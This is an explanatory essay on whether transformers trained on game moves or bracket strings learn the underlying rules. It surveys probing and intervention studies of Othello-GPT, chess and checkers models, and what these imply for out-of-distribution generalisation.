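# Do language models learn the rules of games and grammars, and what does that imply about how they generalise?

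## What it means to learn the rules of a game or a grammar

A language model is a program that predicts how a sequence continues. Most language models work on text, but they can be trained on any sequence of symbols, such as the moves of a chess game, the turns of a taxi ride, or a row of brackets. Researchers have trained models on lists of moves or strings of symbols without giving them the rules, and almost all the moves and strings these models produce are legal or well-formed. Researchers still disagree about what the models learn. They may learn the rules that generated the data, a large number of local patterns that agree with those rules nearly everywhere, or something in between. These possibilities are hard to tell apart on ordinary test data, but they lead to different behaviour on unusual inputs.

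### Sequence models and transformers

A token is one unit of a sequence, such as a word or piece of a word in text, or a square in the record of a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave their Othello model a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, so a whole game is a sequence of at most 60 tokens. The tokens don't encode where the squares are on the board, so nothing in the input marks C4 as the neighbour of B4.

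A sequence model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training it does this at each point of each training sequence, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model gets no other feedback. At each turn, a game record contains the move the player chose but omits the other legal moves, and it contains no illegal moves labelled as illegal. As Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, training on strong players' games therefore gives a model no means of separating an illegal move from a strategically bad one.

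Most of this research uses one kind of network, the transformer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. An input step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors. In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted sum of information from other positions (never later ones, in a model that generates sequences) to each position's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

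If an Othello model keeps a record of the board, that record has to be in its activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the colour of the disc on E6, from the activations. To find out whether the property affects the output, they perform an intervention, changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves change to match.

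### Rules as languages, and the board as a state

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates those strings. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a very small grammar for balanced brackets with any number of bracket types. With one type, the grammar has a placeholder X and two rules, one that deletes X and one that replaces it with ( X ) X. Starting from X and applying these rules until no placeholder remains always produces a balanced string, such as "()", "(())" or "()()". Linguists and computer scientists call such a grammar context-free because its rules can replace X regardless of the symbols around it.

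A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one token at a time. Its current state and the token it reads determine its next state. A finite automaton can check whether brackets match if the nesting depth is limited. It cannot do this for unlimited depth, because it would need a different state for each possible number of open brackets.

The legal games of Othello or chess form a language in this sense. Balogh and Jelasity write W(s) for the set of moves that are valid after the sequence s. A game record is valid when each move in it belongs to W(s), where s is the sequence of moves before it. W(s) depends only on the state, which is everything about the past that affects which continuations are legal. In Othello, the state is the position on the board and whose turn it is. In chess, it also includes a few facts that the board does not show, such as whether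 a king has moved and so lost the right to castle. Two games that reach the same state by different moves have the same legal continuations. Because a board has finitely many squares with finitely many possible contents, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) can treat such games as finite automata, although the automata are enormous.

Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start in the centre, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move consists of placing a disc so that it outflanks the opponent, which means that an unbroken straight or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the outflanked discs,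 in every direction. A line cannot skip over the player's own discs, and only lines that run through the new disc count, so flips do not set off further flips. Players forfeit a turn if they cannot outflank any discs, but may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs of their colour showing wins.

Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs, which keep changing. In the Federation's sample game, Black opens at C4, and White can then legally reply only at C3, E3 or C5. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board. But a disc may flip many times, so finding its current colour requires replaying the game. Memorising every game is also impossible, because the game tree has roughly 10^58 branches.

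### Brackets nested at most two deep

The difference between memory, pattern and rule is easier to see in a language small enough to work out by hand. One such language has a single type of bracket, nested at most two deep, and an END token that ends the string. The state is the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so an automaton with three states is enough for this language. At depth 0 the legal tokens are "(" and END, at depth 1 they are "(" and ")", and at depth 2 only ")" is legal.

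A model that has only memorised its training strings can reproduce only those strings. There are 2^(n−1) strings with n pairs of brackets, so a complete list for twenty pairs has 524,288 entries, and it includes no strings with twenty-one pairs.

We can replace the list with a table that gives the next token from the last two. Away from the start of a string, there are four cases.

| Last two tokens | Depth | Legal next tokens |
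|---|---|---|
| "((" | 2 | ")" |
| "))" | 0 | "(" or END |
| "()" | 0 or 1 | at 0: "(" or END; at 1: "(" or ")" |
| ")(" | 1 or 2 | at 1: "(" or ")"; at 2: ")" |

After "((" or "))", the table can determine the depth. After ")(", it cannot distinguish depth 1 from depth 2. For example, "()(" and "(()(" end in the same two tokens, but another "(" is legal only after the first. Suppose the training strings are sampled as in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), so that wherever a string can either open a bracket or instead close one or end, it opens a bracket half the time. Depths 1 and 2 are then equally common after ")(", and the next token is "(" a quarter of the time. A table that reproduces the training frequencies will therefore give "(" a probability of one quarter after every ")(", although "(" is illegal at half of these positions. Including the similar errors after "()", the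 table produces an illegal token at about 9% of all positions.

A longer window greatly reduces the errors. Any "((" or "))" inside it determines the depth, so the table fails only when all the brackets in the window alternate. With ten tokens instead of two, the same calculation gives roughly one illegal token in 1,800. No window is long enough to remove the flaw, because "()()()(" and "(()()()(" can be extended indefinitely and still end the same way, but a test on typical strings would have to be large to detect it.

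Whether a table must make errors depends on what counts as an error. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if, after every valid sequence that can continue, the single token it picks is valid. Even a table that sees only the last token can be sound by this definition, if it always closes after "(" and always opens after ")". Its choices are legal at every depth, although it has no information about the depth and never ends a string. A stricter test requires the whole set of legal next tokens. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) scores models on brackets this way, and notes that a model that gets every set right can also decide whether a complete string belongs to the language. A table with a fixed window cannot pass this test, because the correct set after ")(" varies with the depth.

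Unlike the tables, the automaton keeps a count of the depth. Its instructions for depth 1 apply after every history that leads to depth 1, including histories that no training string contained. Each line of a table is a heuristic, a condition that gives the right answer in some range of cases without computing the general rule.

### World models and surface statistics

People had opposite expectations about whether language models learn rules. Sceptics, as Li and colleagues describe them, think a model may perform well by memorising "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that produced the sequence. Their arguments range from philosophical to mathematical. Their practical worry is that correlations found in training may fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training data never or almost never contained. The ten-token table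 gives this worry some support, because training rewards good prediction on typical data, and a model can predict such data well without counting.

The opposing expectation is that a model that learns to predict well enough will come to represent the process itself. The main argument for this is that representing the process is simpler than storing a table. Three states do perfectly what a ten-token table with more than 150 entries does imperfectly, and no table could be large enough to hold every possible history of a board game. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) includes a bias towards low complexity in its theory, alongside the training task and the architecture. It also describes the empirical findings as mixed and notes that "world model" has no precise definition.

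Some of the confusion is verbal. In robotics a world model is often an explicit simulator that computes imagined futures, whereas an implicit world model, in the terms of *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), is knowledge encoded in learned representations. Research on games and grammars concerns the implicit kind, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition of it. Let w be the actual situation, such as an Othello game in progress; α(w) the input that the network receives, here the list of moves; and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, for instance a linear one, recovers from them a simplified description φ(w), such as the contents of the board:

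g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The definition requires g to be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could work out the board from the moves by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. To exclude trivial cases, the definition also requires that no equally simple function can recover the description directly from the input or from the output. In Othello, the input condition rules out whether a square is occupied, but not the colour of its disc. Whether the description causally affects the network's output is a separate question, which the researchers test by intervention. The network only has to represent the current state, not simulate the effects of moves.

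### Chess as a test bed

The method of studying these questions through board games goes back to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021). Other researchers had already trained transformers on chess moves, mainly to see how well the models played. Toshniwal and colleagues wanted to know whether a model kept track of the pieces. They used chess because the true state is known exactly at every move, which is almost never the case in natural language.

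They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on games in a notation that gives each move as a starting square and an ending square, so that f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. When the model is given the game so far and only the starting square of the next move, its next token is a prediction of where that piece will go. In one example, a white bishop on f1 can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it may have failed to track what kind of piece is on f1, because no bishop moves that way. If it predicts g2, it may have failed to track the pawn already on that square.

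The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games, after openings that did not occur in training. The share of the model's predicted squares that were legal rose from 74.0% with 15,000 training games to 92.9% with 50,000 and 97.7% with 200,000. The last figure fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a movable piece other than the one the player had moved. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that transformers can learn to track pieces and predict legal moves, given enough data.

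Their count of the mistakes complicates that conclusion. As the training set grew, moves impossible for the type of piece dropped from 168 in a thousand to 16 and then to 1. Moves through a blocked path fell much more slowly, from 48 to 30 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 25 to 12. To avoid these last two mistakes, the model has to combine the positions of several pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues suggested that it might be mimicking these parts of the rules from its training data without having learned them as a general procedure, but they examined only the model's output. A year later, Li, Hopkins and colleagues applied the method to Othello in order to look inside the network.

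### From legal moves to reliable behaviour

Results of this kind invite an inference about what the model will do elsewhere. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The model's output obeys the rules on sequences that were not in its training data.
2. Output like that requires a representation of the state.
3. The model applies the rules to the state it represents.
4. The model will therefore behave correctly wherever the rules apply.

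The starting observation is weaker than it sounds, because soundness is a claim about every valid sequence and test sets are only samples. A handful of failures in a million moves refutes soundness, and a thousand moves without a failure do not establish it. Even a sound model may be incomplete, leaving out many legal moves, as the alternating bracket table does. Balogh and Jelasity recall a classic result that no learner is guaranteed to recover a language both soundly and completely from examples alone, even when a finite automaton describes it. Later theory shows that soundness alone is achievable under reasonable assumptions.

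Even when a model's output is legal, the model may not be tracking any state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and few people would say that it has a model of the game. Testing on unseen sequences rules out a table of whole games, but not tables of fragments. And in some games so many moves are legal that a predictor with no representation of the board is nearly always right, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect-4.

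A model may also represent the state without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations in two parts, one containing a perfect world model and the other containing everything the later layers read. A probe would find the board in the first part, but that board would not affect the moves. In most of the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained, the board that a probe recovers has no causal role in the next prediction. A successful probe therefore does not show that a model uses the state, and only interventions can test that directly.

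Finally, a model can use the state correctly in some situations but not in others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model local if it works in only some of the situations the network may encounter, and they speculate that general-purpose systems can have only local world models. They also think many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. Correct behaviour by such a network in one position would be poor evidence of how it behaves in a position where it relies on a heuristic.

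The brackets show how this can happen even when a model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a model trained on strings nested at most two deep learns the three-state automaton exactly, and is then given "(((". If the rule was "balanced, and at most two deep", the input is illegal and has no correct continuation. If the rule was the context-free grammar, the input is a valid beginning, but the model has no state for it. The training strings fit both rules equally well. Something similar could hold for ordinary prose. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* cites linguistic work according to which three levels are enough to model the nesting of clauses in the main European languages. If that is right, a model limited to three levels would handle nearly everything people write in those languages.

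## Whether a model trained on Othello moves keeps track of the board

Li and colleagues looked inside an Othello model to find out whether it keeps track of the board, because counting its legal moves cannot show this. Most later research on the question reuses their network, data or method.

### Othello-GPT and its errors

Othello-GPT, named after OpenAI's GPT language models, is a transformer with eight layers. After each layer, its activations at each move form a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, using four-fifths of the roughly 140,000 they had and keeping the rest for testing. They trained another on 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. Championship players avoid many legal moves because the moves are bad, so the best predictions for their games give those moves low probability. In the random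 games all legal moves are equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives each of them the same probability and every other square zero.

The error rate is the share of positions in the test games where the model's most probable next move was illegal. It was 0.01% for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the model trained on championship games, and 93.29% for the untrained network. The championship model also had less than a hundredth as much training data as the random-game model, so expert play does not explain the whole gap between them.

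A game of Othello can open in four ways. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million random games that left out one of these openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree from training. The model trained on these games still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences absent from its training data, so it cannot simply be looking up whole sequences it has stored. It could still be using a memory of positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and some boards from the missing quarter also occur in the other three. Li and colleagues point out that the network receives only moves, so a memory of positions would be useful only if the network could already identify when two sequences lead to the same board. The test also leaves open the possibility that the model relies on short patterns.

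### Reading the board from the activations

To test whether the trained network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues ran it on many games and saved its activations after each move. A simple program replayed each game to record the true contents of every square. Keeping the network's parameters fixed, they then trained probes to predict from the 512 numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white, and tested the probes on activations they had held back.

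Li and colleagues tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers and picks the largest. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways and might be working out the board by itself. As a control, they trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random parameters. An untrained network also passes on some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board by itself should succeed there too.

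| Network | Linear probe: errors across layers | Nonlinear probe: errors across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, and probes do better than this even on the untrained network. Most of the improvement comes from detecting which squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 24% of the time, and the linear probes do only slightly better than this, even on the trained networks. The nonlinear probe does far better, with an error rate of 1.7% after the seventh layer of the model trained on random games. On the untrained network it gains almost nothing over the linear probe, so its success depends on something that training put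 into the activations.

The representation is not perfectly up to date. Li and colleagues sorted the squares by how long they had been in their current state and found that the probes were most accurate on squares that had changed some time ago, but not too long ago. They interpreted this as a delay before the network registers a change, followed by gradual forgetting.

### Mine and yours

The control rules out a probe that computes the whole board state itself, but the probe could still compute part of it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this had happened. They also used linear probes on the same trained network, but they labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

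A little algebra shows why this matters. For some occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t

Let m be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then the product of m and t, with +1 meaning black. Suppose the activations contain m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of the two, but no weighted sum equals their product. If the four combinations of m and t are equally common, neither is correlated with the colour, and a linear probe fitted to them does no better than chance. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.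 The network was tracking whose disc was on each square, and the nonlinear probe was converting that into black or white.

With the new labels, the accuracy of the linear probes rose from 90.9% in the earliest activations to 99.6% near the end of the network. That is better than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes achieved with the old labels, while linear probes with the old labels stayed at about 75%. For comparison, guessing the most common content of each square at each turn gives 61.8%. (Their control on an untrained network is hard to interpret. It came out at 34–37%, below even the score for always answering "empty", whereas Li and colleagues got over 70% from linear probes on a network with random parameters.)

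Encoding discs as the current player's or the opponent's is natural in hindsight, because the rules treat both players alike. If every disc on a board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that match this code. Some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the sequence, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. After the first layer's attention step, a probe can already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. A linear probe can also identify which discs the latest move flipped.

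After this episode, a failed probe is weaker evidence that a property is missing from the activations, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues call this mistake "projecting our preconceptions". They give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of a distance. Some people would call that a nonlinear representation of distance, and others a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the formula uses.

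### Changing the board inside the network

The imaginary network of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, whose later layers never read its perfect board, would pass every test described so far. Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the network. In one of their examples, the disc on E6 is white and the aim is to make the network proceed as if it were black:

1. Run the network on the game so far, up to the fourth layer, and take the activations x at the latest move.
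2. Read the board from x with the nonlinear probe, and compute a number L that measures how far this reading is from the desired board, which differs from the real one only at E6.
3. Adjust x in small steps that reduce L, leaving the probe as it is: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of a step. Continue until the probe reads E6 as black.
4. Put the adjusted activations back and run the next layer. That layer also takes in activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board and partly undo the change, so repeat the adjustment after every remaining layer.
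5. Count the legal moves on the changed board, and take that number of squares from the top of the network's predictions. The error is the number of legal moves missing from this selection plus the number of illegal moves in it.

On 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play, the average error was 0.12, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions scored against the same changed boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

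The unreachable boards are the more informative test. No training game led to them, so even a very long table of move sequences would have no entry for them. Yet the model's predictions almost exactly matched the moves that the rules would permit. This is strong evidence that the later layers compute the moves from a representation of the squares, but weaker evidence that they apply a general rule. Each changed board differs from the real one in a single square, so a large collection of patterns, each covering a few squares, could also produce the right moves.

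It also mattered which layers Li and colleagues changed. When they intervened only in the last layers, the probe still decoded the new board, but the model's predicted moves did not change to match it, apparently because too little computation remained to work them out. Intervening in the earliest layers also worked poorly, since the board is not yet represented reliably there. These results fit a network that builds the board in its first half and derives the moves from it afterwards.

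They then used the same technique to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. In the random-game model, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. If a move captured discs along two lines, breaking one line did not remove the prediction, which is correct because one line is enough. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it predicts good moves.

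A sceptic could still worry about step 3. Gradual adjustment is a powerful search method, and it might find activations that satisfy the probe and disturb the output in some way unrelated to how the network normally works. Nanda and colleagues removed the search. A linear probe has a fixed direction d for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, and they simply added a multiple of it to the activations:

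x′ = x + αd

With this change, the average error after recolouring a disc was 0.10, against 2.72 for the original predictions. They could also erase a disc, which no Othello move does, with an error of 0.02 against 2.73. This suggests that the network uses that direction to represent the square, since adding one fixed vector would otherwise be unlikely to produce the right set of moves for a different board. They had to add the vector at enough of the layers. Otherwise, they suggest, later layers can recover the old board from information left by earlier layers, or the network repairs the change.

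### Seven more models, and checkers

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), the largest of which have about seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of 20 million random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but after only two million games their error rates were 7.6–16.6%. Models trained from scratch on championship games reached 3.6–5.7% with far fewer than two million games, so learning from random play seems to need much more data. Pretraining on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage and often made the results worse. When models trained on the full random set had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to 2.8–6.2%.

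The finding that models learn to predict legal moves therefore replicates well across architectures, but the evidence about their internal representations is less convincing. Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes because they can pick up spurious correlations, and because using a separate probe for each square does not measure how the squares relate to one another. They instead compared the models directly by looking for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. On random games, the average similarity after mapping was between 74% and 93% when they trained the map on matched positions, and between 73% and 97% when they trained it without information about which positions matched. They regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probe results.

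That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison is only between models and does not involve the true board. Two networks that receive the same moves may develop similar activations because both encode the moves. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games and chose illegal moves 27–38% of the time on random games, so their similarity cannot depend on tracking the board well. The interventions in Othello-GPT answer the original complaint better than the mapping does. Changing the disc on one square alters which other squares along the line are legal, and a network could not produce that effect without information about how the squares relate.

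*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) set transformers a harder learning task, using checkers. It trained them to predict game records one character at a time, from an alphabet of 17 characters, so they had to learn even that "11-15" is a move between two squares. One experiment used 22,607 human games and another used 16 million random games. On human games, about 99% of an eight-layer network's moves were legal, compared with about 90% for a four-layer network. Linear probes with the "mine" and "yours" labels read the board much better from the trained networks than from untrained ones, and better from the deeper layers of the largest network than from its early layers.

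The model trained on random games produced very few valid games even after 600,000 training steps, yet the probes read the board from it about as accurately as from the model trained on human games. The strict scoring may partly explain the low number of valid games, since one wrong character invalidates a whole game. Joshi and colleagues did no interventions and describe their own measure as a weak signal. Still, the result casts doubt on the inference that a model can play legally if probes can read the board from it.

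### One network, two sets of rules

The same list of moves leads to different boards under different rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) used this to study what a network does when its training data mix two games. The networks are the same size as Othello-GPT, and each mixed network trained on 20 million random matches of each of its two games, with no label to identify the game. The games were ordinary Othello and three variants. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a captured line flip. In DelFlank, captured discs disappear, and a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own. Iago is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares. All the networks predicted the legal moves almost perfectly.

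The mixed networks used largely the same representation of the board for each game. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary Othello and added its directions to the activations during a game of NoMidFlip or DelFlank. This changed the predicted moves nearly as reliably as using a probe trained on the game being played.

The results for Iago show that the shared code does not depend on the names of the squares. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and Iago have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. After the best rotation, which turns all the vectors together without stretching them, the similarity is 0.98. Shuffled directions also reach 0.68 after their best rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can be adjusted in many ways to improve the fit. Chawla and colleagues then estimated a single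 rotation from the activations. When they fed the network an ordinary Othello game and applied this rotation at one layer, they obtained nearly perfect predictions for the corresponding game of Iago. This worked at every layer except the last. They tested this rotation only on Iago, which has the same rules as Othello, so the result does not show that one game's code can be turned into another's when the rules conflict.

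Conflicts arise when a sequence s is legal in two games but leads to different boards. Write W₁(s) and W₂(s) for the legal next moves in each game, and |W₁(s)| and |W₂(s)| for how many there are. The best prediction for a move x then weights the games by how likely each is to have produced the sequence:

P(x | s) = P(game 1 | s) · [x ∈ W₁(s)] / |W₁(s)| + P(game 2 | s) · [x ∈ W₂(s)] / |W₂(s)|

A network trained on a mixture of Othello and NoMidFlip games uses one shared representation of the board and a small additional mechanism to tell the games apart. The feed-forward part of layer 4 marks the squares on which the two games disagree, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes this information on. Chawla and colleagues could choose the game by changing these components. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello,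 and they could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. Disabling the mechanism reduced the total probability on valid moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so a test of overall legality would have made its loss look minor. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

The mixture with DelFlank shows more about what a network tracks. Random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Of the 20 million in training, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19 to still be legal at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. When they gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe at layer 5 read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network represents the DelFlank board well on typical DelFlank games. But sequences legal in both games nearly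 always come from ordinary Othello, so training gave the network almost no incentive to represent the DelFlank board for them.

### How often Othello-GPT breaks the rules

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had the random-game model play 1,000 games by itself, sampling each move from its probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 11.5% of the games. They also calculated the probability that the model gives to illegal moves, which reaches 7.1% by move 58. These figures don't contradict Li and colleagues' 0.01%, because they measure something different.

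Li and colleagues checked only whether the model's most probable move was legal, while Cao and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the illegal moves. Suppose ten moves are legal, and a model gives each of them 9.98% and spreads the remaining 0.2% over illegal squares. Its top choice is always legal, but a program that draws moves from these probabilities will pick an illegal one about once in 500 moves, so about one game in nine will contain an illegal move.

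The 7.1% is also not the figure for a single move, although the caption of the graph describes it that way. According to the appendix, the curve accumulates the risk over the game. If pₜ is the total probability of illegal moves at move t, the curve shows

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

averaged over the games that are still legal at that point. An even spread over 58 moves would put the risk at a little over 0.1% per move. Because the total accumulates, its rise towards the end of the game is not by itself a sign that the model gets worse at late moves. By the definition of soundness that considers only the top choice, Othello-GPT comes very close, while somebody who samples whole games from it will get an illegal one fairly often.

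Cao and colleagues also tested whether violations could be detected from the activations. They inserted illegal moves into legal games and trained a linear probe on the activations at those moves. Given an illegal and a legal move from the same position, the probe rated the illegal one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe sorted moves into four categories with 78% accuracy: legal moves, moves to occupied squares, moves that capture nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is odd because occupied squares are the easiest part of the board to read.

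Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. The activations tend to change less from one move to the next when the move is illegal, and a detector based on this picks out the illegal move about 68% of the time. The figure rises to about 75% when a sparse autoencoder first processes the activations. This is a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few learned features. Both results are too weak for practical use, partly because the detector that works on the raw activations also flagged 37% of the legal moves in the comparison at the chosen threshold. It is also unclear whether the network uses this information. Training contained no illegal moves, so an illegal move may just produce unusual activations, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work.

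One comparison tests more directly whether the model tracks the board. In each of 1,000 positions, it paired a legal move that flipped a particular disc with another that left that disc alone. The disc's owner, as decoded by the probe, changed only after the move that flipped it. So the activations follow the effect of the specific move, at least in the simple case where it flips a single disc.

### Whether the board decides the move

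The interventions justify concluding that Othello-GPT uses the board that a probe can read from it, but they don't justify the same conclusion about other networks. Most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models appear not to use the board that a probe can read, and nobody has shown that a checkers model does. The championship version of Othello-GPT should also be considered separately, because its board is less accurate and Vafa and colleagues found that the model often treats identical positions differently.

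Even the random-game model may have ways to find legal moves without using the board. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the network's provisional predictions picked out all the legal moves. If the network always derived the moves from the board, the board should come first. In the first half of the game, the board generally did come first, except in some opening positions where both appeared in the same layer, perhaps because the network had memorised those positions. From about move 30 onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on.

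Legal moves rarely depend on all 64 squares, so the network may have computed the relevant part of the board before the moves. But when Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 90% of the squares, and again with only the squares that make the legal moves legal, the network still computed the moves first in many endgame positions. They suggest that a shortcut becomes available late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The network may then be able to predict legal moves from which squares are empty and what surrounds them. The probes also become less accurate in the endgame. Either the network no longer needs a complete board by then, or it fails to compute one and has learned to predict moves without it.

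The network makes some use of the board despite the shortcut. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc after move 30, the predictions shifted to the legal moves of the new board, with an average error of 0.112, against 1.988 for the original predictions. They suggest that the network either has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or uses a simple method to make a rough prediction in its early layers and corrects it later using the board.

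## Whether the model applies a general rule or many local ones

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. The interventions show that it uses the board, but not how it computes the board or the legal moves. A programmer would write a short procedure for each. The first would replay the game move by move to find the board, and the second would search the eight directions from an empty square for a line of discs to outflank.

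Othello-GPT cannot replay a game this way. A full game takes up to 60 updates, each starting from the board that the last one produced, and the network has only eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. It also cannot simply finish the board after one move and update it after the next, because a layer has access only to what lower layers computed at earlier moves. If layer 5 completes the board, only layers 6 and 7 can use it at the next move. The network must therefore do much of the work in parallel, using a shortcut that may be nothing like the programmer's procedure.

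### A rule and a complete list of its cases

Here, a network uses a general algorithm if it applies the same computation to every case of the rule, and so also gives the right answer in cases left out of training. It uses a collection of heuristics if separate components handle separate cases, and each component became accurate through training on examples of its own case.

In Othello, a general rule and a set of local rules can give identical answers. A disc placed on the corner A1 can capture along the row, the column or the diagonal, and each capture needs a line of one to six opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. That makes 3 × 6 = 18 patterns, and a move to the empty corner is legal exactly when at least one of them is present. The other 21 squares on these lines have 3^21 possible arrangements, about ten billion, and checking for the 18 patterns gives the right answer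 for all of them. The same count gives 16 patterns for each edge square that isn't a corner and 15 or 17 for each square further in, for a total of 960 over the 60 squares where a player can move. A network with one neuron for each pattern would need fewer than 6% of Othello-GPT's 16,384 feed-forward neurons.

A bag of heuristics need not make mistakes, because on a board of fixed size a complete list of patterns gives the same answers as the rule. The two would give different answers on a 9×9 board, where the corner has three more patterns that follow from the rule but are missing from the list. Nobody can test this on Othello-GPT, because it has no tokens for a ninth row or column.

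However, the list assumes that the board is already known. Working out the board is harder, because the network has to determine which discs a move flipped before it has computed the full board. Its early layers may have to rely on conditions that are usually, but not always, correct.

### How the network works out whose disc is where

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from a 2024 project on the network, traces one such condition. A neuron in a feed-forward network computes a number from the activations, and the network adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the activations. Neuron 421 in layer 1 becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is the right update if the move captured the discs on B4 and C4, since D4 must then hold another of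 the capturing player's discs. Neuron 377 in layer 0 keeps neuron 421 inactive when B4 is empty, using information that attention heads bring from the list of moves.

The condition leaves out the colours of the discs, so neuron 421 also becomes active in games where the move to A4 was legal because of some other line and captured nothing on this one. The project's researchers found that the network then settles on the correct contents of B4 and C4 only in later layers. They also found that the neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, so a disc played at A5 would need another neuron.

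Other observations also fit the idea that the network combines many fallible conditions whose effects add up. Its representation of a square often switches back and forth through the first five layers. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because moves to edges and corners are rarely legal early in the game. But the case study examines only one condition closely, and it presents the idea that the network builds the whole board from similar conditions as a hypothesis still to be verified. The project's overall conclusion was also a best guess, and its researchers could not rule out that the network contains a compact algorithm too.

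### Neurons that detect legal moves

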